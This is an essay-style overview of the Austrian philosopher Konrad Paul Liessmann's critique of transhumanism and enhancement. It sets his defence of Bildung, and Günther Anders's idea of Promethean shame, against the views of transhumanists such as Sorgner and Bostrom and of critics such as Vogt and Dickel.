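# Konrad Paul Liessmann's critique of transhumanism, human enhancement and the "new human"

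## Liessmann, transhumanism and the idea of a new human

Konrad Paul Liessmann (born in Villach in 1953) is an Austrian philosopher and essayist who doubts that technology can perfect human beings or that anyone should want to replace them with something better. He studied German literature, history and philosophy at the University of Vienna, and held its chair in the methods of teaching philosophy and ethics from 2011. He officially retired in 2018 but stayed on under a special contract until the end of 2020.

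Much of his work is for readers outside the university. He wrote a column for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* from 2016 to 2020 and then one for the *Wiener Zeitung*. He has directed or co-directed the Philosophicum Lech, an annual public philosophy symposium in the Alpine village of Lech, since its founding. About 100 people came to the first meeting in 1997, and later ones drew more than 600. He edits the symposium's books, including *Neue Menschen!* (2016). The 2026 symposium was about letting AI think for us.

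Liessmann writes repeatedly in his own books about education and about Günther Anders, the philosopher of technology, whom he knew in the last decade of Anders's life. In *Theorie der Unbildung* (2006) and *Geisterstunde* (2014), he attacked school reforms that replace knowledge with testable competences. The historian Morat (2006) recommends Liessmann's 2002 study of Anders as an introduction to the philosopher's life and work.

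### Enhancement, transhumanism, self-optimisation

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, genetics, implants or other technology to improve healthy people rather than to treat illness. A pilot who takes a pill to concentrate better on a long flight is enhancing herself. The example comes from Küenzlen, Heilinger and colleagues (2016), in *Der Neue Mensch*, an essay collection from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). The sociologist Sascha Dickel, one of the contributors, distinguishes enhancement from therapy by its aim. Therapy requires an illness and ends when normal health returns, while enhancement has no such end point.

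Transhumanism is a movement to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan beyond their present biological limits. Most of its goals lie in the future, so there are few everyday examples. The closest is a person who has a magnet implanted to gain a new kind of sense impression. Dickel describes three routes that transhumanists discuss: parents editing their children's genes, adults gradually replacing parts of themselves with implants, and copying a mind onto a computer. The last is by far the most radical, because it assumes that the brain is exchangeable hardware on which consciousness runs as software.

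Self-optimisation is much more modest. It is the continual effort to improve one's own body, mind and performance, often by measuring them. Someone who walks round the block again because their step counter has not reached 10,000 is optimising themselves. The sociologist Stefanie Duttweiler points out in the same collection that the dictionary defines an optimum as the best result attainable under given conditions. Most self-optimisers accept those conditions and change what they eat or how they sleep without trying to alter their genes.

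A runner who logs her times and trains to beat them, for example, is optimising herself. If she takes a drug to beat them, that is enhancement. A transhumanist would look forward to bioelectronics that let the runner go faster than any human ever has.

The borders are less firm than the definitions suggest, and people on both sides of the argument have reasons to blur them. Dickel notes that enthusiasts treat today's small interventions as a bridge to a transhuman future, while opponents treat them as the top of a slippery slope. Both views depend on looking far enough ahead, so it matters which practice a critic is discussing. Jan-Christoph Heilinger, the philosopher who gave the example of the pilot, distinguishes her wish to do a responsible job well from a competitor's wish to get ahead of everyone else, and both from the hope of remaking the species through heritable changes. He finds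 the pilot's reason the easiest to defend, provided she already has proper training, rest and working conditions. He advises restraint about remaking the species, since people can judge a posthuman life only from a human point of view.

### The new human before biotechnology

The idea of the new human (*neuer Mensch*), that humanity can be remade into something better, is far older than any of these techniques. Gottfried Küenzlen, a Protestant theologian who wrote a book on the idea's history, reserves the term for a change in what a human being is, as opposed to gradual improvement. By that standard, mind uploading would qualify but a step counter would not.

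Küenzlen begins with initiation rites, which were supposed to turn the novice into a different being. Christianity gave the idea the form that shaped Europe. In his letter to the Ephesians, Paul tells believers to put off the old human and put on the new one, created in God's likeness. The first Christians believed that this new human had already entered history in Christ and that they shared in him, but that the full renewal of humanity and the cosmos was still to come. From Augustine to the Reformers, Western theologians held that people cannot renew themselves by their own effort, which Luther summed up in the rule that we are to be human beings and not God.

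That restriction fell away in the Enlightenment. In 1793, during the Revolution, the French philosopher Condorcet foresaw a time when the sun would shine only on free people who recognised nothing above them but their own reason. Küenzlen reads this as a confession of faith in which history replaces providence. He thinks the really new element in it, and in later revolutionary movements, is the belief that human beings can *produce* the new human in this world by their own action. Dickel adds that education became an instrument for making a new type of person. If people start out as blank slates and society shapes them, then changing the laws and the schools changes human nature.

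By the 1920s the expectation of a new human had spread across the political spectrum. Ernst Jünger wrote in 1922 that war was a great school and that the new human would be like the soldiers. Trotsky promised in 1924 that the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe and Marx, and that some would rise higher still.

The sociologist and historian Sabine Haring compares what the two totalitarian states then did. The National Socialists made supposed racial purity the precondition for becoming a new human, so they divided people from the start into valuable and inferior, with unequal claims to life. They meant to organise the lives of those who qualified from cradle to grave. In 1936 the youth leader Baldur von Schirach set out to give Hitler all of that year's ten-year-olds as a birthday present, and he recruited about 90 per cent of them. Membership in the Hitler Youth became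 compulsory in 1939. Physical training ranked first, character second and academic learning last.

The Bolsheviks had a different theory but built similar institutions. Anatoly Lunacharsky, the first Soviet commissar for education, argued that the state had to reshape people's senses, will and character as well as teach them. The educationist Slata Lilina saw the family as an obstacle because she thought parents' love made children egoistic. She wanted children to receive "rational love" from a wider social family instead. The Pioneers, founded in 1922, and the Komsomol took over part of the parents' role. Haring concludes that both regimes were fighting modern individualism, and that the project of the new human shows their totalitarian character especially clearly.

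After 1989 this kind of hope seemed to be over. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama had announced the end of history, and with it the end of attempts to create a different humanity. In 1999 he partly retracted this, writing that the social engineers of the past had perhaps had tools too crude to alter the natural basis of human behaviour, and that biotechnology might supply better ones within a few generations. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier reported in 2014 that the small elite running the cloud computers confidently expected technology to make them immortal.

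Küenzlen and Dickel disagree about how much earlier attempts to create a new human tell us about today's. Küenzlen sees the same wish to become God in the promise of the perfect human. Because earlier attempts ended in terror against the "old" people who would not go along, he thinks this history should frighten us. He defends instead a dignity that comes from accepting finitude and imperfection. Dickel stresses that today's enthusiasts, unlike earlier ones, don't call for a collective plan or decree. They leave the decision to each person (or each parent) and don't even say what the finished human should look like. He describes the new human as an empty shell to be filled with individual wishes and upgraded without end.

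Dickel's distinction weakens the inference from past to future. The violence Haring describes came from states that controlled schools, youth leagues and police, and a shared hope of perfection does not by itself recreate that control. But people can still be under pressure without state decrees. Heilinger gives the example of students who take medication before an exam that decides their careers. He thinks their choice is far from free, even though nobody orders them to take it.

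### Bildung

*Bildung* is a slower way of changing a person. The German word refers to the humanist idea of education as forming oneself through knowledge and culture, valued for its own sake. Liessmann explained what he takes it to include in *Akademische Bildung*, a speech from his faculty's degree ceremony that a journal reprinted in 2013.

Liessmann was responding to a run of plagiarism scandals. The German defence minister Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg had resigned over a copied doctoral thesis, after the chancellor had tried to keep him by saying that she had hired a politician, not a research assistant. Liessmann finds the remark revealing. He argues that if politicians define a degree as job training, the quality of the scholarship in it hardly matters and cheating becomes a minor offence. He grants that universities must prepare people for work and that most graduates will never do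 research, but he wants universities to do more than that.

First, he wants graduates to understand what science is, that its results are always provisional, and how it relates to religious or traditional knowledge. Second, he wants them to have a historical sense, which means recognising that whatever exists came about partly by accident and could have turned out otherwise. He calls this an exercise in modesty, and sees the belief that the present is superior to the past in every respect as a sign of *Unbildung*, the lack of Bildung. Third, he wants them to refine their feeling and judgement, which includes command of language, a sense of beauty, a sense of justice and tact. He thinks people without a sense of beauty cannot perceive that things have worth apart from usefulness and profit, so he considers it more than a leisure skill.

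Liessmann insists that no test can detect this. Individual character, chance, experiences and encounters play too large a part, and a professor's bearing often teaches more than the slides do. He does not mention enhancement in the speech, yet the contrast is easy to see. The pilot with her pill can name the capacity she wants to raise and check afterwards whether it rose. Bildung also changes a person, but nobody can write the specification in advance. (The price is that an outsider has trouble telling whether a university has provided any.)

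### Promethean shame

Günther Anders (1902–1992) approached the same subject by starting from the machine. Born Günther Stern, he studied with Husserl and Heidegger, fled Germany in 1933, spent 14 years in exile in America and settled in Vienna in 1950. His main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("the obsolescence of the human"), appeared in 1956. *Prometheanism* (Mueller, 2016) includes an English translation of its essay on shame, but a full translation of Anders's book appeared only in 2025.

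Liessmann has done much to keep Anders in print and under discussion. He organised the first international symposium on Anders, in Vienna in 1991, and edited the resulting volume, *Günther Anders kontrovers*. Dries (2018) takes that volume as the starting point for his survey in *Günther Anders aktuell*. Liessmann has chaired the International Günther Anders Society since 2012, and he and Bernhard Fetz led the research project behind Anders's letters in *Gut, dass wir einmal die hot potatoes ausgraben*.

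Promethean shame is Anders's term for the shame people feel at the perfection of the machines they have made. His argument begins with what he calls the Promethean gap, the failure of human faculties to keep pace with one another. Anders writes that we can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do, and that we can kill hundreds of thousands of people without being able to mourn them. The body lags furthest behind, staying the same while products improve from one model to the next.

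The second step is comparison. In March 1942, in California, Anders visited a technical exhibition with an acquaintance he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He also hid his hands behind his back, as though ashamed of how clumsy and outdated they were beside the machines. Anders soon stopped looking at the machines and watched only T.

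According to Anders, T. was ashamed of having been born instead of made. Engineers had calculated every part of the machines, whereas T. owed his existence to the blind and ancient process of conception and birth. He was therefore also ashamed of himself, as the faulty result of that process.

From this Anders derives the last step, the wish to become a product. The self-made man of the nineteenth century wanted, out of pride, to owe nothing to anyone. His successor also wants to be made, but out of a sense of inferiority, because he is the one unmade thing among so many manufactured ones. For Anders, Prometheus has won too completely and now asks, as "the court dwarf of his own machine park", who he is anyway. *De Günther Anders al transhumanismo* (Ballesteros, 2020) draws out the resulting reversal, in which things appear free because they are open to revision every day, while the human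 being, stuck with the body of his ancestors, appears unfree.

Anders read his diary entries to others and recorded three objections. One listener said that people ought to be proud of machines, since "we" made them. Anders replied that 99 per cent of people had not made them. Most people see the machines as goods in a shop window, often ones they cannot afford, and even the workers who build them see only a fragment of the process and leave no trace in it that they could be proud of. Another listener thought the shame was just the familiar reduction of people to things. Anders thought it went a stage further, because T. suffered from *not* being a thing.

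The remaining objection, and the most awkward, is that nobody has ever observed this shame. Anders answered that ashamed people hide their shame, often behind indifference or brazenness. That is true of shame in general, but it means that lowered eyes and a swagger would both confirm the theory, so it is hard to say what behaviour would count against it. T. himself never said that he was ashamed; he may have been awed, or bored. Anders openly defended exaggeration as a method, arguing that half-formed attitudes are invisible unless someone exaggerates them. His account is therefore better read as an interpretation of an age than as a finding about how most people feel. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects from the left that Anders blames mechanisation for what capitalism does and does not make clear who could resist.

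Anders did not oppose machines as such. He wrote in 1980 that the task was to find the point at which our "yes" to technology turns into scepticism or a plain "no" (quoted in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*). Ballesteros shows that two supporters of enhancement, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, describe almost the same gap as Anders, between what modern technology lets us do and what we are morally capable of. They would close it by improving people's moral dispositions with drugs or genetic engineering. Anders wanted people to train their imagination instead, and to refrain from acting where they cannot picture the consequences.

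## The 2015 symposium and the book Neue Menschen!

The 19th Philosophicum Lech, held from 16 to 20 September 2015, was titled *Neue Menschen! Bilden, optimieren, perfektionieren* ("New humans! Educate, optimise, perfect"). The title listed both remedies, training and technology, together. Zsolnay published a volume of the same name, edited by Liessmann, in 2016.

The Philosophicum Lech's *Von fesselnden Vorträgen und früher Vorfreude*, a press report on the 2014 meeting, announced the 2015 theme a year in advance. The report is promotional and describes every lecture as a success, but it gives an idea of who speaks at Lech. The 2014 theme was guilt and atonement. The criminal law professor Reinhard Merkel spoke on free will, a forensic psychiatrist described his cases, and the brain researcher Gerhard Roth closed the programme.

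In her editorial for APuZ (2016), the issue that contains Küenzlen's and Dickel's essays, Anne Seibring writes that the idea of the new human had by then shifted from the collective to the individual, and that genetic modification and digitalisation had replaced education and politics as the means of creating one. On that account, *bilden* is simply the older technique for the same purpose, so anyone who defends Bildung as Liessmann does has to show that its purpose is different.

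The three verbs in the title differ in who sets the goal, whether the work can ever be finished, and what happens to people who fall short. Liessmann answers much of this for *bilden* in his own speeches and essays, but other writers are more useful on *optimieren* and *perfektionieren*. The comparison as a whole is an interpretation of the title and should not be attributed to him.

### Bilden

A year after the Lech volume, in *Warum es so unangenehm ist, gebildeten Menschen zu begegnen* ("why it is so unpleasant to meet educated people"), Liessmann (2017) complained about how widely the word Bildung is now used. He wrote that it covers everything from playing sounds to a child in the womb to showing pensioners how to use the internet. In his view, people invoke it wherever some other institution has failed, and whoever invokes it is always right.

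The *Gebildete*, the educated person who ought to be the goal of all this effort, has almost vanished from the vocabulary. Liessmann finds that no stage of official education aims to produce such a person, whether compulsory schooling, the competence-based school-leaving exam or the Bologna bachelor's degree. People must instead acquire "competences", such as the ability to work in a team.

Liessmann's goal is therefore a kind of person, whereas the ministries have a list. It is less clear who sets his goal. In his graduation speech, he gave chance and personal encounters a large part in Bildung, so neither the teacher nor the student can fully describe the result beforehand. It is also hard to imagine an end point for Bildung if it depends on whom one happens to meet.

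An article from AK Wien, Vienna's Chamber of Labour, cites the historian Reinhart Koselleck's observation that the German concept of Bildung was primarily theological at first. The verb *bilden* has an active sense, to create or shape, but in theology it had a passive one, because human beings received their form from God, who had made them in his image (*Bild*). The goal of Bildung was therefore originally set by God. The humanist version kept the idea of growing into a form but did not specify what that form should be.

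In *Mensch sein und doch erst werden müssen*, the medical ethicist Christiane Woopen (2022) began a lecture by asking her listeners how they had become the people they are. She told them that whether they thought first of their parents, their job or some great event, they would tell a story. This offers a way to recognise the result of Bildung, since a person who has gone through it can tell such a story, including the wrong turnings, while someone who has optimised her running times can show a curve. Woopen does not oppose optimisation, which her subtitle calls unavoidable.

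Without an exam, nobody can formally fail, but educated people still notice who has not read what they have read. Those they look down on cannot prove them wrong by passing a test. Competences are fairer in this respect, which is a point in favour of the reforms that Liessmann attacks.

### Optimieren

A thermostat is optimisation in its purest form. *Cyborgs sind auch nur Menschen* (Damberger 2015), an essay on education and technology, uses it to explain cybernetics, the theory of control and communication that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. The resident sets a target temperature, and the device measures the room temperature, compares it with the target and turns up the heating if necessary. Once the target is set, the device runs without human involvement.

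Like a thermostat, a step counter measures and compares, but the wearer, rather than a heating system, has to act on the result. She may have chosen the target of 10,000 steps herself or kept the manufacturer's default. The loop works equally well either way, and nothing in it prompts her to ask whether more steps are what she needs.

Other people also help to set the target. In their introduction to a collection of essays on the body and technology, Beinsteiner and Kohn write that the pressure to optimise one's body long came only from the retouched models and actors in the mass media. They think smartphones and social networks have changed the nature of that pressure. People can now also compare themselves with colleagues, who are harder to dismiss as a standard than film stars.

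Optimising can end in principle. If an optimum is the best result under given conditions, as in the dictionary definition that Duttweiler cites, someone can reach it and stop, just as the thermostat switches off the heating. In practice people move the target, and they may not notice that they are doing so. According to the Philosophicum Lech report, the sociologist Harald Welzer spoke at Lech in 2014 of "shifting baselines", in which people fail to notice a gradual change because their sense of what is normal changes with it. His example was the deportation of the Jews. He thought it would have outraged at least part of the population in 1933, whereas eight years later it met with silence, if not applause. A far smaller shift would be enough for people to see taking stimulants for exams as ordinary preparation rather than cheating.

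People who miss a measured target know exactly how far they fell short. That can be useful, since a runner who is four seconds too slow knows how much faster she needs to get. But measuring the shortfall also makes it look like her own doing, even if working nights slows her down.

The same loop can run without a device, as when a curriculum sets a list of competences, tests students on them and sends the weak ones back to practise. By Liessmann's own account of schools and universities, much of what is called Bildung is therefore optimising ("optimieren"), the second verb in his title.

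### Perfektionieren

Unlike optimisers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, does not accept the conditions he starts from. An article from FIfF (2016), a German association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility, quotes his description of human nature as a "half-baked beginning that we can learn to remold in desirable ways". This description leaves open the difficult question of which changes are desirable.

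According to Damberger, the British philosopher John Harris answers that each individual knows best what counts as an improvement. This fits the case of Neil Harbisson, an artist born unable to see colours. He wears a small camera on his head that turns colours into sounds, and he calls it an eyeborg. He says Mozart became a yellow experience. He regards the device as part of his body, and in 2004 he persuaded the British authorities to accept it in his passport photograph.

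Harris's rule that the individual knows best fits less well where parents decide for a child. Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, who are both deaf, chose a sperm donor with a genetic disposition to deafness and had a deaf son, Gauvin, in 2001. They see deafness as a valuable way of experiencing the world and wanted to pass it on. Many people would call this cruel. The rule does not settle whether the parents or the child should judge, and Gauvin, as a newborn, had no view. It therefore offers no guidance on perfecting people who do not yet exist, which is what gene editing for future generations would involve.

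Although the verb seems to imply a final state, enthusiasts leave the finished human undefined, as Dickel observed, so upgrading has no end. Even therapy loses its natural stopping point if one counts ageing as a disease, as the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey does.

The most serious matter here is what happens to those who fall short, because they include everyone who declines enhancement. In zur debatte (2023), the magazine of the Catholic Academy in Bavaria, the Munich social ethicist Markus Vogt summarises the historian Yuval Harari's forecast that people who extend themselves technically will be superior and that their kind will inevitably spread. In this forecast the others are out of date, as T. felt himself to be at the exhibition, though nobody persecutes them.

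Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher in Rome who shares many transhumanist aims, rejects the suspicion that transhumanism is totalitarian. In a lecture printed in *zur debatte* (2023), he maintains that no leading transhumanist wants an authoritarian state and that the movement has no compulsory dogmas. He grants that a libertarian order can encourage hidden paternalism, but he blames libertarianism for that. He also reports that transhumanists disagree about whether people should use the new techniques. Some consider it a moral duty, some think it would be a vice to pass them up, and some consider it a sensible option, which is the only one of these views that doesn't fault people who decline.

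### Three ways to learn Italian

Suppose a student wants to learn Italian. She could take classes for three years and spend a term in Bologna, take the same classes with a stimulant that lets her concentrate for longer, or get a hypothetical implant that makes her fluent overnight. In this example, all three methods work and none harms her.

A student learning Italian the ordinary way may start because a company wants Italian speakers. Then a landlady corrects her subjunctives, a friend lends her a novel, and by the third year the company is no longer part of her plans. This change in her goal as she pursues it is *bilden*, but it isn't guaranteed. Another student in the same class learns the phrases for the exam, passes, and forgets them by August.

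The stimulant changes less than one might expect, because she still has to learn the verbs. Whether it assists her Bildung or her optimisation depends on whether she spends the extra hours on the novel or on past papers. Vogt points to sport, where doping upsets the comparison between competitors, and a graded class has the same problem. But that objection concerns fairness to the other students, so it would not apply if she were learning alone.

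The implant has replaced the vocabulary lists, which few people ever mistook for Bildung. It still looks like the clearest opposite of Bildung, because somebody must have decided in advance what "fluent" means, which dialect to include and how much slang. She has no landlady, and her only story is about the clinic. But she can take the train to Bologna the next morning and read the novel on the way. She still has to develop the historical sense, judgement and tact that Liessmann asks of graduates, and she can start three years sooner.

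Still, she has missed the experience of being bad at a language in front of other people, which teaches patience and some humility. Sensible people could disagree about whether that loss outweighs the three years she saved, and it depends on what she does with the time.

### Language as a parental upgrade

Sorgner's argument challenges the contrast more strongly because it begins with a person's first language, which is learned without study. He criticizes the humanist picture of an immaterial reason in a material body, which he traces through Plato, the Stoics, Descartes and Kant, so applying his point to Liessmann is an inference.

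Sorgner says that a genetic mutation some 400,000 years ago gave our ancestors the preconditions for language. But the mutation alone isn't enough for a child to speak. Parents and culture have to turn the capacity into an ability, which Sorgner calls a parental "upgrade". Because reason develops along with language, he regards it too as a product of the upgrade rather than an immaterial spark.

Sorgner then turns to the word *cyborg*, short for cybernetic organism. "Cybernetic" derives from the Greek for a steersman. Parents steer their children into language, he argues, so human beings are steered organisms and have always been cyborgs. He also argues that the body has no sharp boundary. It contains more non-human than human cells, and a person with a cochlear implant can adjust it from a smartphone. Taking that phone away against the owner's will could count as a violation of bodily integrity.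 If he is right, humanists cannot object to technical enhancement on the ground that it interferes with human nature in a way that education does not.

zur debatte also carries Vogt's direct reply. He agrees that the line between natural and artificial is relative. But in ordinary usage a cyborg is a mixture of organism and machine, and a child who has learned to talk is not one. Vogt would draw the line by what a device does. A hearing aid that restores normal hearing is therapy, and one that picks up frequencies no healthy ear can hear is transhumanist. Sorgner's broader usage takes in both.

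Vogt is right about the word "cyborg", but Sorgner's argument does not need it. He could drop it, keep "upgrade", and still make the awkward comparison between the implant and a first language. The student chose her implant, whereas parents give a child her first language before she can object, and she will probably have it for life. If the trouble with enhancement is that someone else sets the goal, that objection applies more strongly to a first language than to the implant.

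### What is left of the contrast

Vogt thinks Sorgner has not refuted the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's objection that children whose parents have designed them genetically would have to regard themselves partly as products. That would blur the difference between what has grown and what someone has made, and with it the equality between free persons on which our morality rests. This objection applies even if the technology works, unlike Vogt's other argument that genetic engineering cannot foreseeably target anything as complex as moral capacity. Such fears rest on a strict division between subject and object, which the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk dismisses as a decay product of outdated metaphysics.

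One can defend part of Habermas's point without metaphysics. Parents who teach a child to speak do not control what the child says, and the child can soon say no to them. When parents edit an embryo, there is no one yet who can answer them. This difference is real but a matter of degree, because the edited child will also learn to say no and may object to the edit. The argument does not apply to the adult student.

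Sorgner's steersman suggests a better way to distinguish *bilden* from *optimieren*: in *bilden*, the person being changed can revise the goal. A thermostat keeps to the temperature it is given, whereas a child whose upbringing goes well comes to set her own goals, including ones her parents did not have in mind and may not like. This is an interpretation of Liessmann's position, but it agrees with what he writes about chance and about education without a checklist.

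On this reading the contrast survives Sorgner's argument, but the humanist can no longer use it to separate schools from implants. A degree course that drills competences falls on the side the humanist rejects, even though it puts no technology into anyone's body. An implant that gives a student Italian and does not interfere further does no harm to her Bildung. A critic who still wants to reject the implant needs another reason, such as fairness or the pressure on students who would rather not have one.

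Implants that supplied judgement itself would be harder cases. Liessmann wants graduates to have a sense of beauty, and a company might one day offer to install one. The buyer would then admire what the company had decided was admirable. Parents do something similar when they play their own music at home, but their children go on to hear other people's. The decisive question is whether the implant's owner could still come to dislike the things it had made her admire.

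## Self-optimisation and the promise of overcoming human limits

Someone who tires of an implanted taste could keep going back to the company for newer versions. Liessmann described a similar chase in April 2016, in a lecture on the future at the Bavarian Academy of Fine Arts in Munich. His summary of the lecture gives the maxim of the age as "we must not miss the connection" (*Anschluss*, which also means a connecting train) (Liessmann, 2016). People worry about missing the connection to globalisation, to the world's best, to international developments and finally to the connection itself. He grants that this keeps them alert, but it also leaves them in the odd position of waiting for something they are running after.

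### A race without a finish

Liessmann was discussing the future in general, so applying the paradox to self-optimisation is an inference. On this reading, people judge their progress by those ahead of them, who keep moving. By the time a person reaches the point where the others were, they have moved on, so she can improve all her life without catching up.

The weak step is the assumption that people always measure themselves against others. A woman who wants to climb the stairs without stopping for breath has reached her goal once she can do it. But a competitor, as Heilinger points out in the collection by Küenzlen and colleagues, does not want everyone else to improve as well. If she and all her rivals buy and take the same pill, none of them gains an advantage over the others.

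Duttweiler gives a gentler reason why self-optimisation never ends. She compares life to a permanent building site, where people keep making repairs because changing circumstances bring new obstacles or opportunities. Needing repeated repairs does not make a building a failure. Liessmann also could not easily object to endlessness alone, since Bildung has no end point either.

### Who sets the goal

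Duttweiler's own criticism concerns where people's goals come from. She draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used "governing" for any attempt to shape how others behave, whether by a state, a school or a firm. She argues that since the 1970s, those who govern have increasingly treated people as entrepreneurs managing their own health, education and relationships. They prefer incentives to orders, because coercion provokes resistance. Most people already want to be healthy and to make something of themselves. Self-optimisation is therefore a "contact point", where people do what employers and insurers want by pursuing their own goals.

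According to her figures from 2016, slightly more than half of American employers with over 50 staff ran a wellness programme, often linked directly to health insurance. Fitness apps turn jogging into a game, but programmers write the rules, possibly with help from actuaries. Users seldom see this as a problem, and many feel it gives them more control.

Their choices may still be their own, since everyone learns from other people what to want, including people who want to read Goethe. Duttweiler herself insists that this way of governing works only where people really are free to choose.

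Her more convincing complaint is that people have to answer for circumstances they did not cause. Self-help books describe happiness as open to anyone at any time, regardless of money or disability, which leaves the unhappy with only themselves to blame. This objection applies even when a self-help technique works. If a nurse on night shifts learns to meditate and sleeps better, she benefits, but her hospital has less reason to change the rota. Heilinger concludes that society should adapt a defective system to people instead of adapting people to the system.

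The analysis is Duttweiler's and not Liessmann's, though his remark about missing the connection also describes a pace that nobody in particular has chosen.

### Only the coming is left

Liessmann's main argument in Munich was about religion. In the lecture's announcement, *Kein Gott, aber er kommt* ("no god, but he is coming"), he calls modern thinking about the future a secularised and emptied expectation of salvation. Believers used to wait for God to come. Modern people have given up God but still wait for something to come, and they look for it in forecasts and trends, utopias or apocalypses. They treat the future as something that arrives whatever they do, so all they can do is spot it early and adapt. He thinks it would be better to change the things one wants to change.

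Writing about Marx, Liessmann explains that the criticism of religion had to come before all other criticism because religion supplied the terms of every dispute. A critic who looks for religious patterns in technological hope is continuing that work, not calling for a return to faith.

Dickel's account of enhancement fits the word "emptied". He observed in 2016 that none of the great enhancement visions had come true, and that this made no difference to the people who held them. They treat technologies as interchangeable examples, and when one disappoints, they move their hopes to the next.

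The promise of immortality has also lost its connection with morality. In Spektrum's *Wir sind eine todesversessene Gesellschaft* ("we are a death-obsessed society"), an interview from 2006 or later, Liessmann says that nobody can prove the soul immortal, but that Kant thought morality had to assume it so that acting well would be rewarded in the end. A digital backup would preserve people regardless of how they had lived. Duttweiler cites a related point by the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who says that modern society keeps making people feel guilty but has no authority that could forgive them.

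None of this shows that the hopes are false. People once prayed for protection from smallpox, which is no argument against the vaccine. Küenzlen, who also sees a secular faith here, concedes that the human problem lies in the ideas about human beings that accompany gene editing, not in the existence of the technology. This limits the argument to how people talk about the technology and what they expect from it. Transhumanists can also state their hope without religious language. Sorgner (2023) describes them as people who regard technical innovation as the decisive means of improving the quality of a person's life, a claim others can check case by case.

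Some of the people Liessmann seems to be criticising act as he advises. A biologist trying to slow ageing in mice, for example, is changing something she wants to change. Enthusiasts who merely wait for the date on which death will end do not follow his advice, and neither do pessimists who wait for the catastrophe.

Dickel also explains this hope differently. He suggests that society has become so complex that most people doubt anyone can redesign it, so they turn to the body, which still looks open to change. If he is right, transhumanism comes more from political discouragement than from lost faith, and a critic would do better to show that politics can still achieve something.

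### What the body does on its own

In an essay on nakedness, Liessmann (2023), in *Lauter Lügen*, follows Hegel's reading of the expulsion from paradise as humanity's departure from nature into culture, reason and technology. To be human, he writes, is to cover one's nature and restrain the animal in oneself. He can hardly object, then, that technology as such is unnatural. But he thinks people hide their nakedness because they find something in their own bodies that remains beyond their control despite all their efforts, above all desire. (He adds that the average naked body is not much to look at, so covering it is also good manners.)

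Duttweiler describes the body in fitness culture as a display of will and discipline, while Liessmann describes a loss of control over the body. Both accounts can be true of the same person, who may control her weight but not her blushing. Liessmann's essay is weakest where he suggests that this loss of control is final. Doctors can already reduce or restore desire with drugs, and people's lack of full control over something now is poor evidence that they will never have it.

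Liessmann's word for what lies beyond control, *unverfügbar*, became the theme of the Philosophicum Lech in September 2025, "Abenteuer. Lob der Unverfügbarkeit" ("Adventure. In praise of what cannot be controlled"). By then he had shared the directorship with the Swiss philosopher Barbara Bleisch for a year. According to the organisers' report (Philosophicum Lech, 2025), he opened the symposium with the first lines of the *Nibelungenlied*, a medieval epic that he treated as a theory of adventure. He said adventure requires heroes and feasts, but also weeping, mourning and death. Adventurers deliberately seek out what they cannot foresee, he argued, whereas modernity as a way of life is an attempt to eliminate the uncontrollable from nature, technology, relationships, birth and death.

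Liessmann thinks birth is the only thing that still escapes our control. He called the fact that we have no say in our own existence "the great and final scandal of modernity", a complaint close to that of Anders's acquaintance T., who was ashamed of having been born. No invention could give us that say. Parents may one day choose every gene and a company may copy a mind, but nobody can choose to begin existing, because choosing requires already existing. However, little follows from this about how long to live, since someone who never asked to be born may still want to reach 150.

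On the eve of the lectures, the writer Michael Köhlmeier retold three stories and Liessmann interpreted them. Liessmann read Oedipus as a lesson in what people cannot control, because an oracle tempts them to influence the future and their attempt causes the disaster they wanted to avoid. Outside the myth, though, acting on a prediction can prevent harm, as it usually does when people board up their windows after a storm warning.

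The story by Stanisław Lem, the Polish science fiction writer, bears more directly on long life. An astronaut travels at nearly the speed of light and returns 200 years later, having outlived everybody he knew. People celebrate him only because he was friends with someone who stayed at home and became a revered writer. Liessmann found it surprising, given our usual idea of progress, that poetic exploration ranks above the technological feat.

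The opening lecture could be extended into an argument that life needs death to give it shape, because a good life contains real risk and risk requires the possibility of losing everything. This argument would apply at most to the uploaded mind that Dickel describes, which could make as many copies of itself as it liked. Someone who does not age can still die in a fall, and would lose more years than a person who ages.

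Speakers at the same symposium also gave reasons to doubt the first premise. The Heidelberg classicist Jonas Grethlein pointed out that adventures are stories, and that people listening to Odysseus's wanderings already sense that he will get home. The philosopher Robert Pfaller argued that vitality comes just as much from festivals, rituals and habits. Grethlein supported Liessmann on another point, saying that attempts to master chance produce new blows of fate. Carmen Possnig, a doctor in the European Space Agency's astronaut reserve, described spending 13 months at an Antarctic station, where people have to adapt to isolation, darkness and extreme cold. Her stay was as real an adventure as any discussed at Lech, even though she would not have survived the first week without technology.

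### Whose overman?

Some transhumanists claim Friedrich Nietzsche as a forerunner in the wish to surpass humanity. In *Also sprach Zarathustra*, written between 1882 and 1885, the prophet Zarathustra announces that "man is something that shall be overcome" and teaches the *Übermensch*, or "overman", who is to surpass present humanity.

Transhumanists disagree about whether their movement is connected to Nietzsche's philosophy. Bostrom rejected the connection in 2005. He traced transhumanism to the rationalist Enlightenment, which Nietzsche attacked, and considered the resemblance superficial. Zamosc (2021), in *Joyful Transhumanism*, names Sorgner as perhaps the commentator who has done most to defend the opposite view, that the affinities are real and deep.

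In *Ethik des Kopierens und die Philosophie des Transhumanismus*, the philosopher Miriam Ommeln rejects the claim for different reasons. She sets medical treatment aside and argues that a cyborg is a kind of copy, because engineers have to measure a body and remodel it on some pattern before they can fit implants into it, often using an easy analogy such as the brain as a computer. Nietzsche despised people who want to be like somebody else. He also doubted that an intellect can determine its own limits, which he compared to a match trying to test whether it will burn. Above all, Zarathustra condemns those who hope to slip out of their bodies, and Ommeln concludes that nobody who uses technology to escape the body can be an overman.

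Ommeln's last argument works well against uploading, but less well against the runner with bioelectronic legs, who wants more from her body and doesn't want to leave it. Ommeln acknowledges that the passage was aimed at Christianity and that she is applying it to transhumanism. This is fair only if transhumanists resemble believers who long for another world, so her argument depends on the same comparison as Liessmann's Munich lecture.

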